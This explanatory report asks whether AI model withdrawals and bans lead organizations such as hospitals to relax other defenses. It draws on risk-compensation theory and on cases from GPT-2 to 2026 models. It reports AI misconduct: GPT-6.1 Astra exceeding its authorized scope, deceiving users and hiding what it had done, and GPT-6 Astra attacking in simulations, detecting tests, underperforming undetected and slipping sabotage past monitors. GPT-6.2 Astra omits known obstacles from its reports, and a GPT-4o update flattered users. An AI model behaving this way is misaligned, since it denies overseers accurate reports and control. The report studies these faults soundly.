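# Do AI model withdrawals and bans lead people to relax other defenses?

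## What is a model withdrawal, and what is risk compensation?

AI companies sometimes decide that a model is too dangerous to release, and governments and employers sometimes ban one. These decisions remove a source of danger, but they may also make other people less careful. An organization that hears the news may patch its software more slowly, watch its networks less closely or lose interest in further rules. Researchers on road safety and public health call a similar effect risk compensation, and have argued about it for half a century. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether it also follows the removal of an AI model, so most of the evidence comes by analogy from cars, medicine, security software and product recalls.

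On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

Suppose a hospital's security team reads this after a summer of emergency patching, installing fixes for software flaws within hours or days instead of waiting for the next scheduled update. The work is expensive. In *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*, from Becker's Hospital Review, Sha Edathumparampil, the technology chief of Baptist Health South Florida, describes constraints on hospitals, including thin or negative margins and the need to keep clinical systems running. The team would like to slow down and wants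 to know whether it can.

In this case, the cancellation took away nothing that attackers already had. At most, it kept a stronger model from reaching them in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Jain named two evaluations on which the cancelled model did worse than its predecessor. One concerned staying within the authorized scope of a task, and the other concerned reporting the actions taken. Neither has much to do with how well an outsider could use the model to break into a hospital. The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had been on the market since September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI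 did strengthen its protections against misuse before launching that model.

### Kinds of removal, and who decides

A *withdrawal* is a developer's decision to cancel, hold back or take back an AI model because of its dangers. A *ban* is a government's or employer's order forbidding a model, a product or a use of AI. Each term covers quite different situations, and the differences affect how much of the danger goes away.

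A **cancelled release** is the developer's decision, usually made under rules it wrote itself. OpenAI's rules are in its Preparedness Framework, which sets the precautions the company will take at each level of risk (Fortune, 2026). Cancelling a release does not delete the model. Fortune also reports that a model OpenAI had never released played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI startup, and that OpenAI has since deactivated the model. A developer can go further and restrict its own internal work. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking ability in the coming Astra model, it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

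In a **restricted release**, the developer lets selected organizations use the model, but not the public. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit security flaws, giving access to companies that maintain critical software so they could fix flaws in it. The developer therefore also decides who gets a head start on defense. Edathumparampil, the Florida technology chief, told Becker's Hospital Review that health care seemed to be missing from the list of organizations with access.

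A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone. The "AI Kill Switch Act", a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require companies to keep the ability to switch off, throttle or suspend a model, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But a developer can't switch off copies of a model once people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make it work). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as a reason for delaying an open model in 2025, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*).

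**Government or workplace ban.** A government can ban a product on its territory, and an employer can ban it on the company's machines and accounts. The product remains available elsewhere, and people may switch to another with the same danger, which is called *substitution*.

An authority imposes a **ban on a use** when it forbids one use of a model but leaves the model available. For example, a school might allow a chatbot for revision but forbid it in exams.

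A recall can reduce the danger people already face, while a cancelled release only prevents that danger from increasing. The headlines may look alike, and a reader who mistakes a cancellation for a recall will wrongly conclude that the world has become safer.

### The other defenses

*Other defenses* means every precaution besides the withdrawal or ban. Nobody runs all of them.

| Defense | Who runs it |
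|---|---|
| Patching | Software makers write the fixes; the organizations that use the software install them |
| Monitoring | Developers watch for misuse of their models; security teams watch their own networks |
| Access limits | Developers decide who may use which abilities; organizations control accounts and divide up their networks |
| Staff rules and recovery plans | Employers |
| Personal caution | Anyone who uses AI, or who might receive a message written with it |
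| Further regulation | Legislatures and agencies, under more or less pressure from voters |

The hospital controls only part of this. It cannot install a fix that its supplier has not written, and some of its older systems will never get one. Outside bodies also influence how quickly it acts. In June 2026, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws fast and put off low-risk ones, and recommended the same approach to everyone else (CISA, 2026). The health-care coalition CHAI plans to write playbooks for defending against the most capable models, according to *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (Hughes, 2026).

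### Risk compensation and its neighbors

*Risk compensation* is taking more risk, or less care, because one feels better protected. For example, a hockey player might put on a helmet and then hit opponents harder. The player still cares about getting hurt but thinks it is less likely. In disinhibition, by contrast, a person stops caring about the risk, as someone who is drunk might. *Give PrEP a chance* (2019), an article on HIV prevention by Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina, points out that the scientific literature has often used the two terms interchangeably.

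*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies risk compensation to AI. It cites the argument that seat belts can lead to riskier driving, and uses it to criticize safety work that improves single components of an AI system but neglects the setting in which people use them. This analogy doesn't establish whether AI users show the effect, or how large it is.

*Risk homeostasis* is a much stronger theory than risk compensation, which says only that people may offset some of a safety gain by taking more risk. Wilde proposed in 1982 that populations maintain a target level of risk, as *Alignment Backfire* (2026) recounts, and Rojas Castro and colleagues liken the supposed mechanism to a thermostat. The theory predicts that if a road is widened and straightened, drivers will speed up until the trip feels as dangerous as it used to. If the theory were right, safety devices would bring no lasting gain unless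 something also changed the target.

The share they give back is the *offset*:

offset = 1 − (actual benefit ÷ expected benefit)

In an invented example, a hospital faces a 10% yearly chance of a serious break-in, and a recall would cut this to 8% if the hospital changed nothing else. If the team then patches more slowly and the chance ends up at 9%, the offset is 50%. If it ends up at 10%, the offset is 100%, as risk homeostasis predicts. At 11%, the offset is 150%, and the hospital would have been better off without the recall.

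People can also take less care for other reasons. *Moral hazard* is taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss, like the owner of a fully insured car who stops locking it. *Crowding out* is a fall in one party's safety effort caused by another party's effort, as when householders stop shoveling snow from the sidewalks because the city has started to clear it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a similar problem in the bargaining between a company that creates a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it. In that model, weak regulation can backfire, but suitable standards for both parties make the product safer than it would be with no regulation.

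*False reassurance* is a belief, produced by a measure or a message, that the *residual risk* (the danger that remains after the measure has taken effect) is lower than it is. For example, a family might sleep soundly because they have a smoke alarm, unaware that its battery is dead. A related belief is *implied safety*, the inference that whatever the authorities or the developer did not remove must be safe. Someone who reads that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons might conclude that GPT-6 Astra, which is still on sale, is harmless.

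Of these, only false reassurance and implied safety necessarily involve a mistake about the danger. The car owner, for example, knows that thieves exist. A clearer announcement could therefore correct a hospital's false reassurance, but it would do little about a hospital that cuts back on security because its insurer will pay or because it expects the big AI companies to find the flaws for it.

### The claim in four links

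"Withdrawals make people relax" bundles together several claims, each of which could be false while the others are true:

1. People notice the removal.
2. They judge the danger to be lower because of it.
3. They take less care as a result.
4. The lost care reduces the benefit of the removal, or outweighs it.

Each link needs its own measurement. Researchers can survey hospital security staff to learn whether they have heard of a cancelled model, and can ask them before and after the news how likely they think an attack is. They can measure care through behavior, such as how many days staff take to install a fix after its release. The last link needs figures on actual harm, or at least a decent estimate of how much harm delays in patching cause.

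Rojas Castro and colleagues criticize HIV prevention research for testing one link in the theory of risk compensation and reporting a result about another. Many studies measured behavior but not perceived risk, although the theory depends on it, and then treated a change in behavior as if it showed that the protection had stopped working. According to Rojas Castro and colleagues, a clean trial would have to compare people who believe that a measure protects them with people who believe that it does not. Ethics rules this out in medicine, but it looks easier with AI news, since a researcher could give two groups of security staff the same patching decision and mention a withdrawal to only one. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) already uses this type of design, with a new rule that reduces the risk in half of the scenarios, but its subjects are language models,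 not people.

The same work summarizes a review by Hedlund from 2000, which found risk compensation in some settings and none in others. The result depended on how visible the safety measure is, how much effect people think it has, how much they want to change their behavior, and how much control they have over the situation. Visibility affects whether people notice a removal, and perceived effect affects whether they think it lowers the danger. Motivation and control affect whether they then take less care. Our hospital has a strong motive to patch less, because patching costs money and interrupts clinical work. It has only partial control, since suppliers decide when fixes arrive. It is uncertain whether Hedlund's factors apply to a security department, because the research has dealt almost entirely with injury and health risks to the person who makes the choice.

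### When less care is justified

People who take less care are not necessarily making a mistake. Precautions require money, time and patience, so it makes sense to take fewer of them when a danger shrinks. A hospital that has installed the fix for a flaw, for example, should end the overtime it was spending on that flaw. The worry about withdrawals concerns only falls in care that are larger than the facts justify. A positive offset does not by itself show that anyone was foolish either, because a hospital may reasonably accept slightly more risk than the minimum in exchange for fewer nights with its records system offline.

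How would a security team know which side of the line it is on? CISA's directive gives a usable test, because it tells agencies when they may wait. The deadlines run from 3 to 60 days, and some flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, lists the four questions that set the urgency:

- Can outsiders reach the vulnerable system?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers already exploit?
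- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

Withdrawing an AI model does not change whether outsiders can reach a system, whether the flaw is already on the list, or how much control an attacker would gain. It could change whether the attack can be automated, but only if the attacker had no other tool that could do the job, which was unlikely in the fall of 2026. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) describes a November case in which intruders' AI agents took over a university server through a flaw that had no fix.

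What counts as taking less care also depends on the kind of removal. If the hospital had planned to hire extra staff for October because it expected GPT-6.1 Astra, the cancellation is a fair reason to reconsider the hiring, but not to cut the patching it was already doing against models that remain in use. A team can also relax more than the facts justify without being careless, if the announcement it relied on left out information it needed. In that case, the fault lies with whoever wrote the announcement.

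### The opposite prediction

A withdrawal might just as easily frighten people into taking more care. A company's willingness to give up the revenue from a finished product is evidence that the danger is real, and other companies may be close to building the same thing.

Some hospital executives talked this way after Anthropic restricted Mythos. One told Becker's Hospital Review that Jefferson Health, in Philadelphia, was arranging same-day patching windows. Scott Dresen, the security chief of Corewell Health in Michigan, was assuming that such abilities "will become broadly accessible" and planning to withstand and recover from attacks as well as prevent them. The executives were describing plans, so their statements don't establish that anybody patched faster. News of the restriction also arrived together with news of what the model could do, so we can't tell how much each influenced those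 plans.

The two predictions differ at the second link, where people judge the danger to be lower or higher than before. Both could come true at once. Security staff might take a cancellation as a warning, while the public or a hospital's finance department takes it to mean the problem is solved. A study that reported only the average could then show no change, even though the people who control the budget had relaxed.

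## Which AI models have been withheld or banned, and what risk remained?

How much less careful people can reasonably be after a model is withdrawn depends on what was removed, what attackers and ordinary users can still get, and how soon something comparable arrives. In most of the cases since 2019, something comparable arrived within weeks or months, and older models stayed on the market throughout.

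### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had already slowed one Astra model before it cancelled another. In August 2026, it paused parts of its work on the coming GPT-6 Astra but said it would release the model eventually. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI released the model on September 3, less than a month after that report. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

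OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, the day before its developer conference, where it could have announced the model. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially on tasks that a model carries out without human help.

GPT-6.1 Astra had failed in two ways, doing worse both at staying within its authorized scope and at being honest about its work. Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting that the model pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. Gangwar recounts that it also tried to hide what it had and hadn't done. These failures make each other worse, because a user can catch an agent that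 oversteps if its report is accurate, and can tolerate a sloppy report from an agent that stays within its task.

The canceled model did worse than GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on sale. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published findings about GPT-6 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in the institute's simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, and that some of these attacks involved deceiving software developers. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which is a reason to discount the result. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the behavior concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real.

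OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. At the September launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorized scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior. Both sets of results could be right, since a model may behave better in everyday programming and worse in a scenario that gives it an opportunity to attack. But OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection, and it could sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI said it was still investigating why the model was harder to monitor. As an extra protection, it monitored all of the model's tool use for outside customers, looking for misaligned behavior.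 The cancellation kept a worse model from reaching customers, but the one they already had was showing some of the same faults.

Meanwhile, strong models were getting cheaper. GPT-6.1 Sol went on sale on September 29, one day after the cancellation, and was the first of the 6.1 series to reach the public (Schenck, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes it as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra at coding, computer use and professional work for a fifth of the price, at $2 instead of $10 per million input tokens (pieces of text). That doesn't establish that Sol was nearly as good as Astra at hacking. But someone who knew only that OpenAI had pulled a dangerous model would probably not have expected it to release a cheaper model close to its best one the next day. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),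 dated October 26, covers another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra.

According to Jackson, OpenAI planned to keep using the cancelled model's base model (the large network that a company trains first and then shapes into products) for future versions of GPT-6 while working on the failings, which leaves a danger inside the company. Jackson points out that OpenAI has repeatedly failed to secure its internal models, and that its agents have targeted outside organizations, in one case reaching Australian government medical data. In September, OpenAI had listed its precautions for internal work on Astra-class models, including stricter isolation and an alignment test that a model must pass before employees may use it. Jackson objects that outsiders have to take the company's word for all this.

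OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, so the public waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for a stronger Astra. The new model was available to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers and to developers who build on OpenAI's models (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The September plan makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that this model shares a base with the cancelled one.

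It is unclear from the headline results whether OpenAI had fixed the two problems, and the results on honest reporting are discouraging. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the company's safety overview, in which the 6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those that simulate long working tasks. Those evaluations probably cover staying within scope, though the overview's main points don't mention it separately. When reporting on their own work, however, the new models were *more* likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about. OpenAI had therefore cancelled one model for reporting less honestly than GPT-6 Astra, then released another that was also worse in one respect. GPT-6.2 Astra may well be more honest than the cancelled model would have been, since its decline could be smaller, but these comparisons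 with GPT-6 Astra can't confirm that.

Mowshowitz argues that even the unchanged scores are bad news, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and a model that recognizes tests may behave better in them than in actual use. It was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests. OpenAI again rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity but tightened the protections. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the stricter safeguards may interfere with some legitimate security testing.

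For a hospital worried about intruders, the cancellation only postponed a stronger model by at most seven weeks. It did more for a company that hands its own work to AI agents, because the company avoided several weeks with an agent that overstepped and hid the fact more often than the one in use.

### Other models that developers held back

On September 30, two days after OpenAI's cancellation, Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an AFP story published by Digital Journal, describes Argon as Google's most powerful model and says the company was withholding it from the public "for now". GPT-6 Astra was on general sale at the time, so the restriction withheld another strong model from the public but did not make such models scarce. Late in October, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis published results for Argon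 and another new Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Outsiders had evidently used Argon by then, but a testing firm can get access long before ordinary customers do. It is unclear whether Google has since opened Argon to everyone.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. On June 9, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, adding safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

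Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, discussing a later version of Fable, Fable 5.1, explains that Mythos is the same underlying model with fewer safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. So after June the public had the model, and Anthropic still held back the version with fewer filters. The remaining danger depended on how well the filters worked, because an attacker who got past them would have had something close to the restricted product.

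Restricting Mythos could have given software makers about five months to find and fix flaws before a rival model caught up. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, put the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but found its practical advantage at discovering them unclear. Rivals that only kept to the trend would have needed about seven months to catch up, but OpenAI took about five, releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's own comparison put Astra ahead on the main hacking benchmarks, and Futurum Group notes that OpenAI took Anthropic's scores on such tests from Mythos, not from the filtered public model. Five months is a useful head start for an organization inside the program, but a hospital outside it gained less because it had to wait for its suppliers to find the flaws and send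 out fixes.

The practice goes back to GPT-2, a text generator, harmless by today's standards, that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations at scale, and released only a much smaller one. It then published larger versions in steps. In August, while the full model was still withheld, two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a replica of it. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

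OpenAI delayed its open model for a shorter time. Altman postponed the release in July 2025 for more safety tests, and the company released the model on August 5, after which it could no longer take it back.

All of these decisions held back something new. In April 2025 OpenAI took the rarer step of withdrawing something people were already using, an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the model so eager to please that it would encourage users' anger or rash decisions. OpenAI began to restore the previous version within days. This did reduce the danger people faced, but only to its level of the week before, and a milder form of the same flattery remained.

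### Government bans

Governments have mostly banned services that people already used, so the bans could reduce an existing danger. But each ban covered only one territory, or only some of the computers in it.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The regulator objected that the company had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT had also just leaked some users' data. None of these problems concerned the model's capabilities. Service resumed on April 28, after OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check, and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Italians could still get around the block while it lasted, and *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*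 (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found a significant rise in the use of tools for doing so.

The bans on DeepSeek in early 2025 also had more to do with data than with the model. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose chatbot app became popular that January, and governments worried about personal and official data ending up on servers in China. Italy's regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Several US states, including Texas, barred the product from government systems, as did Taiwan and Australia, whose bans had no end date. South Korea's privacy regulator had the company suspend new downloads in mid-February, but people who already had the app could keep using it, and downloads resumed on April 28.

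How much these bans achieved depends on the danger. Removing the app from a ministry's computers stops documents from reaching DeepSeek through those computers, even if the app is still available elsewhere. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its main model, R1, so anyone could run it on their own machines or rent it from an American cloud company. That avoids sending data to China but doesn't fix any weakness in the model itself, such as a tendency to answer dangerous requests. A civil servant who thinks the ban was a judgment of the model might worry too much about a copy that sends nothing to China, while one who knows the ban was about data might not think to check that copy for other faults.

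Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026 after users of the social network X used it to make sexualized images of real people, including children, from ordinary photographs. Indonesia blocked it on January 10, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines soon after. In mid-January, X announced limits on editing pictures of real people. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access before the end of the month, and Indonesia did so conditionally on February 1, about three weeks after its block began. A national block gives residents only limited protection, because people in other countries can still make fake pictures of them.

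The European Union has since banned this use of AI. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), the ban took effect on December 2, 2026, and covers both AI-generated child sexual abuse material and apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Because it applies to every supplier in the EU market, users can't legally switch to another such app, as they could when a country blocked only Grok. The ban doesn't remove image models that people have already downloaded, and only days after it took effect, it is too early to know how well authorities will enforce it. The same amendment also postponed a much broader set of precautions, the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

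### How much danger went away, and for how long

Developers' withdrawals mostly delayed the release of riskier models. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra delayed a stronger Astra by seven weeks at most. Anthropic's restriction lasted about two months before the public got a filtered model of the same class, and OpenAI took almost nine months to release GPT-2 in full. Only the GPT-4o rollback made anything already in use less dangerous. The other withdrawals slowed the growth of the danger, though other capable models were arriving during the Astra delay.

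The national blocks on ChatGPT and Grok, and South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek downloads, all ended within about ten weeks. Each restricted access in only one country, and imperfectly even there. The bans on government devices and the EU's ban on nudification apps are more durable and have narrower targets. The device bans cover one category of computer, and the EU ban covers one use of AI.

These durations probably understate what withdrawals can do. A model that a company quietly abandons never makes the news and has no successor to end the count. "Comparable" is also a loose standard, because it often rests on a developer's own description of its products. What happens during the delay may matter more than its length. ChatGPT returned to Italy with an age check, Grok returned with limits on pictures of real people, and Fable 5 had filters that Mythos Preview lacked. GPT-6.2 Astra's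 changes were mixed. It had tighter protections against hacking but, by OpenAI's own tests, left out known obstacles more often than the model it replaced.

The hospital's security team could therefore treat most withdrawals as a short deadline extension. It might use seven extra weeks to install fixes, but it would have no grounds for cancelling the work. A ban on an app may justify even less delay, because attackers don't have to obey it.

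| Case | Removed or restricted | Stated reason | Still available | Return, successor or present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Full model | Fake news, spam, impersonation | A much smaller version | Replica after 6 months; full release after almost 9 |
| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | Service in one country | Data protection, no age check | ChatGPT abroad, and in Italy through bypass tools | Back after about 4 weeks |
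| DeepSeek, January–February 2025 | Use on government systems; new downloads in South Korea | Data security and privacy | Downloadable model; the app in most countries | Korean downloads back after about 10 weeks; bans in Taiwan and Australia set no end date |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | An update already in use | Excessive flattery | Previous version of GPT-4o | Rolled back within days |
| OpenAI's open model, July 2025 | Planned release | More safety tests | Other developers' open models | Released on August 5 |
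| Grok, January 2026 | Service in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Sexualized images of real people | Grok elsewhere; other image tools | Back within about 3 weeks, with limits |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Public access | Hacking ability | Access for selected organizations; weaker public models | Claude Fable 5, with filters, after about 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Parts of the development work | Hacking ability | Earlier OpenAI models | Released on September 3 |
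| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Planned October release | Deception, exceeding authorized scope | GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6.1 Sol from the next day | GPT-6.2 Astra after 50 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Public access | Safety concerns | GPT-6 Astra and other public models | Outside test results within about a month; general access unclear |
| "Nudification" apps in the EU, December 2026 | One use of AI, from any supplier | Fake nudes and child sexual abuse material | General image tools; models already downloaded | In force since December 2 |

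## How could a withdrawal lead people to relax other defenses?

Economists explain risk compensation by saying that people take more risks when extra safety reduces the harm they expect. The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that people adjust their behavior to return to the level of risk they accept. Both ideas grew out of research on driving, where the person who gets the safety device also decides how carefully to drive. In an AI withdrawal, by contrast, the developer removes the danger and somebody else decides how careful to be.

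### Peltzman's price and Wilde's thermostat

In a 1975 study of American car safety rules, Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to safety devices by taking more risks. Other researchers have disputed the data, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. Drivers who speed up to arrive sooner or for enjoyment accept a higher chance of dying. Vrolix (2006) explains in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* that with a safety device, each extra bit of speed adds less to that chance. Drivers who kept to their old speed would get the device's whole benefit, but Peltzman expected them to speed up somewhat and keep only part of it. The argument doesn't establish how much of the benefit they would lose, which could be a trivial amount or all of it.

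Suppose a hospital could save $10,000 in overtime by delaying a round of patching for a week, but the delay would add a 0.1% chance of a $20 million break-in. The expected cost of the delay is $20,000, so the hospital patches on time. If a model's withdrawal removed 60% of that danger, the expected cost would fall to $8,000 and waiting would make sense. If it removed only 10%, the expected cost would be $18,000 and the hospital should still patch on time. A well-informed hospital might therefore not react to a withdrawal that removed only 10% of the danger. But a hospital that thought the same withdrawal had removed 60% would delay patching, saving $10,000 while taking on $18,000 in expected losses.

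The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) describes Wilde's theory, risk homeostasis, as a feedback loop. People have a target level of risk, which depends on what they expect to gain and lose from safe and risky behavior. When they perceive less risk than their target, they take more chances. This leads to more accidents, and when people eventually notice, they become careful again. Wilde preferred rewarding people for accident-free work over giving them safer equipment because rewards can change the target.

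Peltzman leaves the size of the offset open, while Wilde expects it to be virtually complete in the end. Their theories also differ on withdrawals that don't change the actual danger. In Peltzman's theory, a rational hospital would ignore the cancellation of a model that attackers never had. In Wilde's, people respond to *perceived* risk, so a headline that makes staff feel safer would lead them to relax even if the danger were the same. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* makes this distinction too, describing homeostasis as a psychological mechanism with no necessary connection to the objective probability of harm.

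Wilde expected people who overrate a safety measure to have more accidents for a while, notice, and go back to being careful. A gap between target and actual risk lasts only if people keep misjudging the danger. That seems quite possible in computer security, since a hospital may go years without a serious break-in and learn little from its own record about whether it has been patching fast enough. By the time the hospital learned of its mistake from an attack, the withdrawn model's successor might have been on sale for months.

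A simpler model from Klebelsberg, which Vrolix also describes, fits withdrawals better than either theory. In this model, safety gets worse when people's *feeling* of safety rises by more than their actual safety. On this view, a cancelled release is riskier than a recall that makes people feel equally safe, because it improves actual safety less.

### What a developer does with extra safety

In *Notes on risk compensation*, Philip Trammell works out the price argument for an AI developer. The developer chooses how capable a system to release, C. If the system causes no catastrophe, the developer values the outcome at C + k, where k is the value of surviving without the AI. A catastrophe is worth zero. The chance of survival falls with capability and rises with the amount of safety work, S:

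survival = e^(−C/S)

The developer chooses the capability C that maximizes e^(−C/S) × (C + k), the chance of survival times the prize. Adding a little capability raises the prize at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer stops when the two rates are equal, which gives C = S − k, or zero if S is below k. When S is at least k, the chance of survival is therefore e^(−(1 − k/S)).

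If k is 0, meaning that the developer considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe, survival is about 37% however much safety work anyone does. Doubling S doubles C, so the offset is 100%. If k is 1, more safety work lowers survival, from 100% at S = 1, where the developer releases nothing, to 61% at S = 2 and 47% at S = 4. Raising S above 1 does harm by making a release worth attempting. Trammell compares this to aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and fewer people would die in crashes.

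This depends on the developer always gaining from extra capability. If the gains stop at some ceiling, safety work eventually helps, because the developer has no reason to push C any higher. The table compares no ceiling with a ceiling of 3, using Trammell's formulas with k = 1.

| Safety work (S) | C without a ceiling | Survival | C with a ceiling of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
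| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 12 | 11 | 40% | 3 | 78% |

A pilot has little to gain from flying recklessly, since it would save passengers only a few minutes, while a racing driver can win by going slightly faster. Trammell therefore expects safety improvements to lead racing drivers to take on much more extra risk than pilots would.

A reader commenting on the post argued that AI developers weren't holding back much for safety's sake. If so, they had little room to take more risk, and safety work would simply make AI safer. Trammell mostly agreed about the present but expected developers to hold back more as systems became more dangerous. The withdrawals of 2026 suggest that some now do. A company that shelves a model over its dangers has room to take more risk, and better safety tools could persuade it to release something riskier.

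Mistakes can make the outcome even worse. If a developer thinks its safety work is twice as effective as it really is, it chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 0, the chance of survival drops from 37% to 14%.

The model fits developers much better than the public. A developer chooses C, profits from it and has a fair idea of what its safety work achieved, whereas a hospital or a voter does not choose C. A withdrawal also cuts C rather than increasing S. In this model a cut in C can only raise survival, so any relaxation would have to come from people the model leaves out. Trammell notes that the same formula could describe anyone who uses something risky. For a hospital, C could stand for security shortcuts and S for the protection it gets from outside. But the ceiling would be fairly low, because a hospital can't save more than the money and disruption its security involves.

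A developer can also judge the risk correctly and still make a choice that is bad for everyone else. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call this the "dangerous valley" in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. In an invented example, a release is worth 100 to the developer and nothing to anyone else, while a catastrophe would cost the developer 200 and society as a whole 2,000. The developer will release the model if the chance of catastrophe is below 50%, but society benefits only if it is below 5%. Safety work that cuts the chance from 60% to 20% therefore leads the developer to release a model it would otherwise have withheld, even though the release leaves society worse off on average. This could happen after a withdrawal if the developer repaired the model enough to make a release profitable but not enough to make it safe for others.

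### What rivals do

Competition makes it more tempting to use a safety gain to increase capability. *Modeling Cooperation's Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* presents a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which companies trade safety against performance. A safety breakthrough lets companies build the same system at less risk, but they can also build a riskier one to beat their rivals, which can cancel the safety benefit. Total safety rises reliably only once companies reach a level of performance that is too expensive to exceed. This limit acts like Trammell's ceiling. The same spending may also buy less safety in a more capable system, which *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models as a "safety tax".

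*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three developers. When Gan made safety research more productive, the developers raced faster, which offset 26–34% of the gain. These figures come from a scenario in which racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, so they illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate the real danger.

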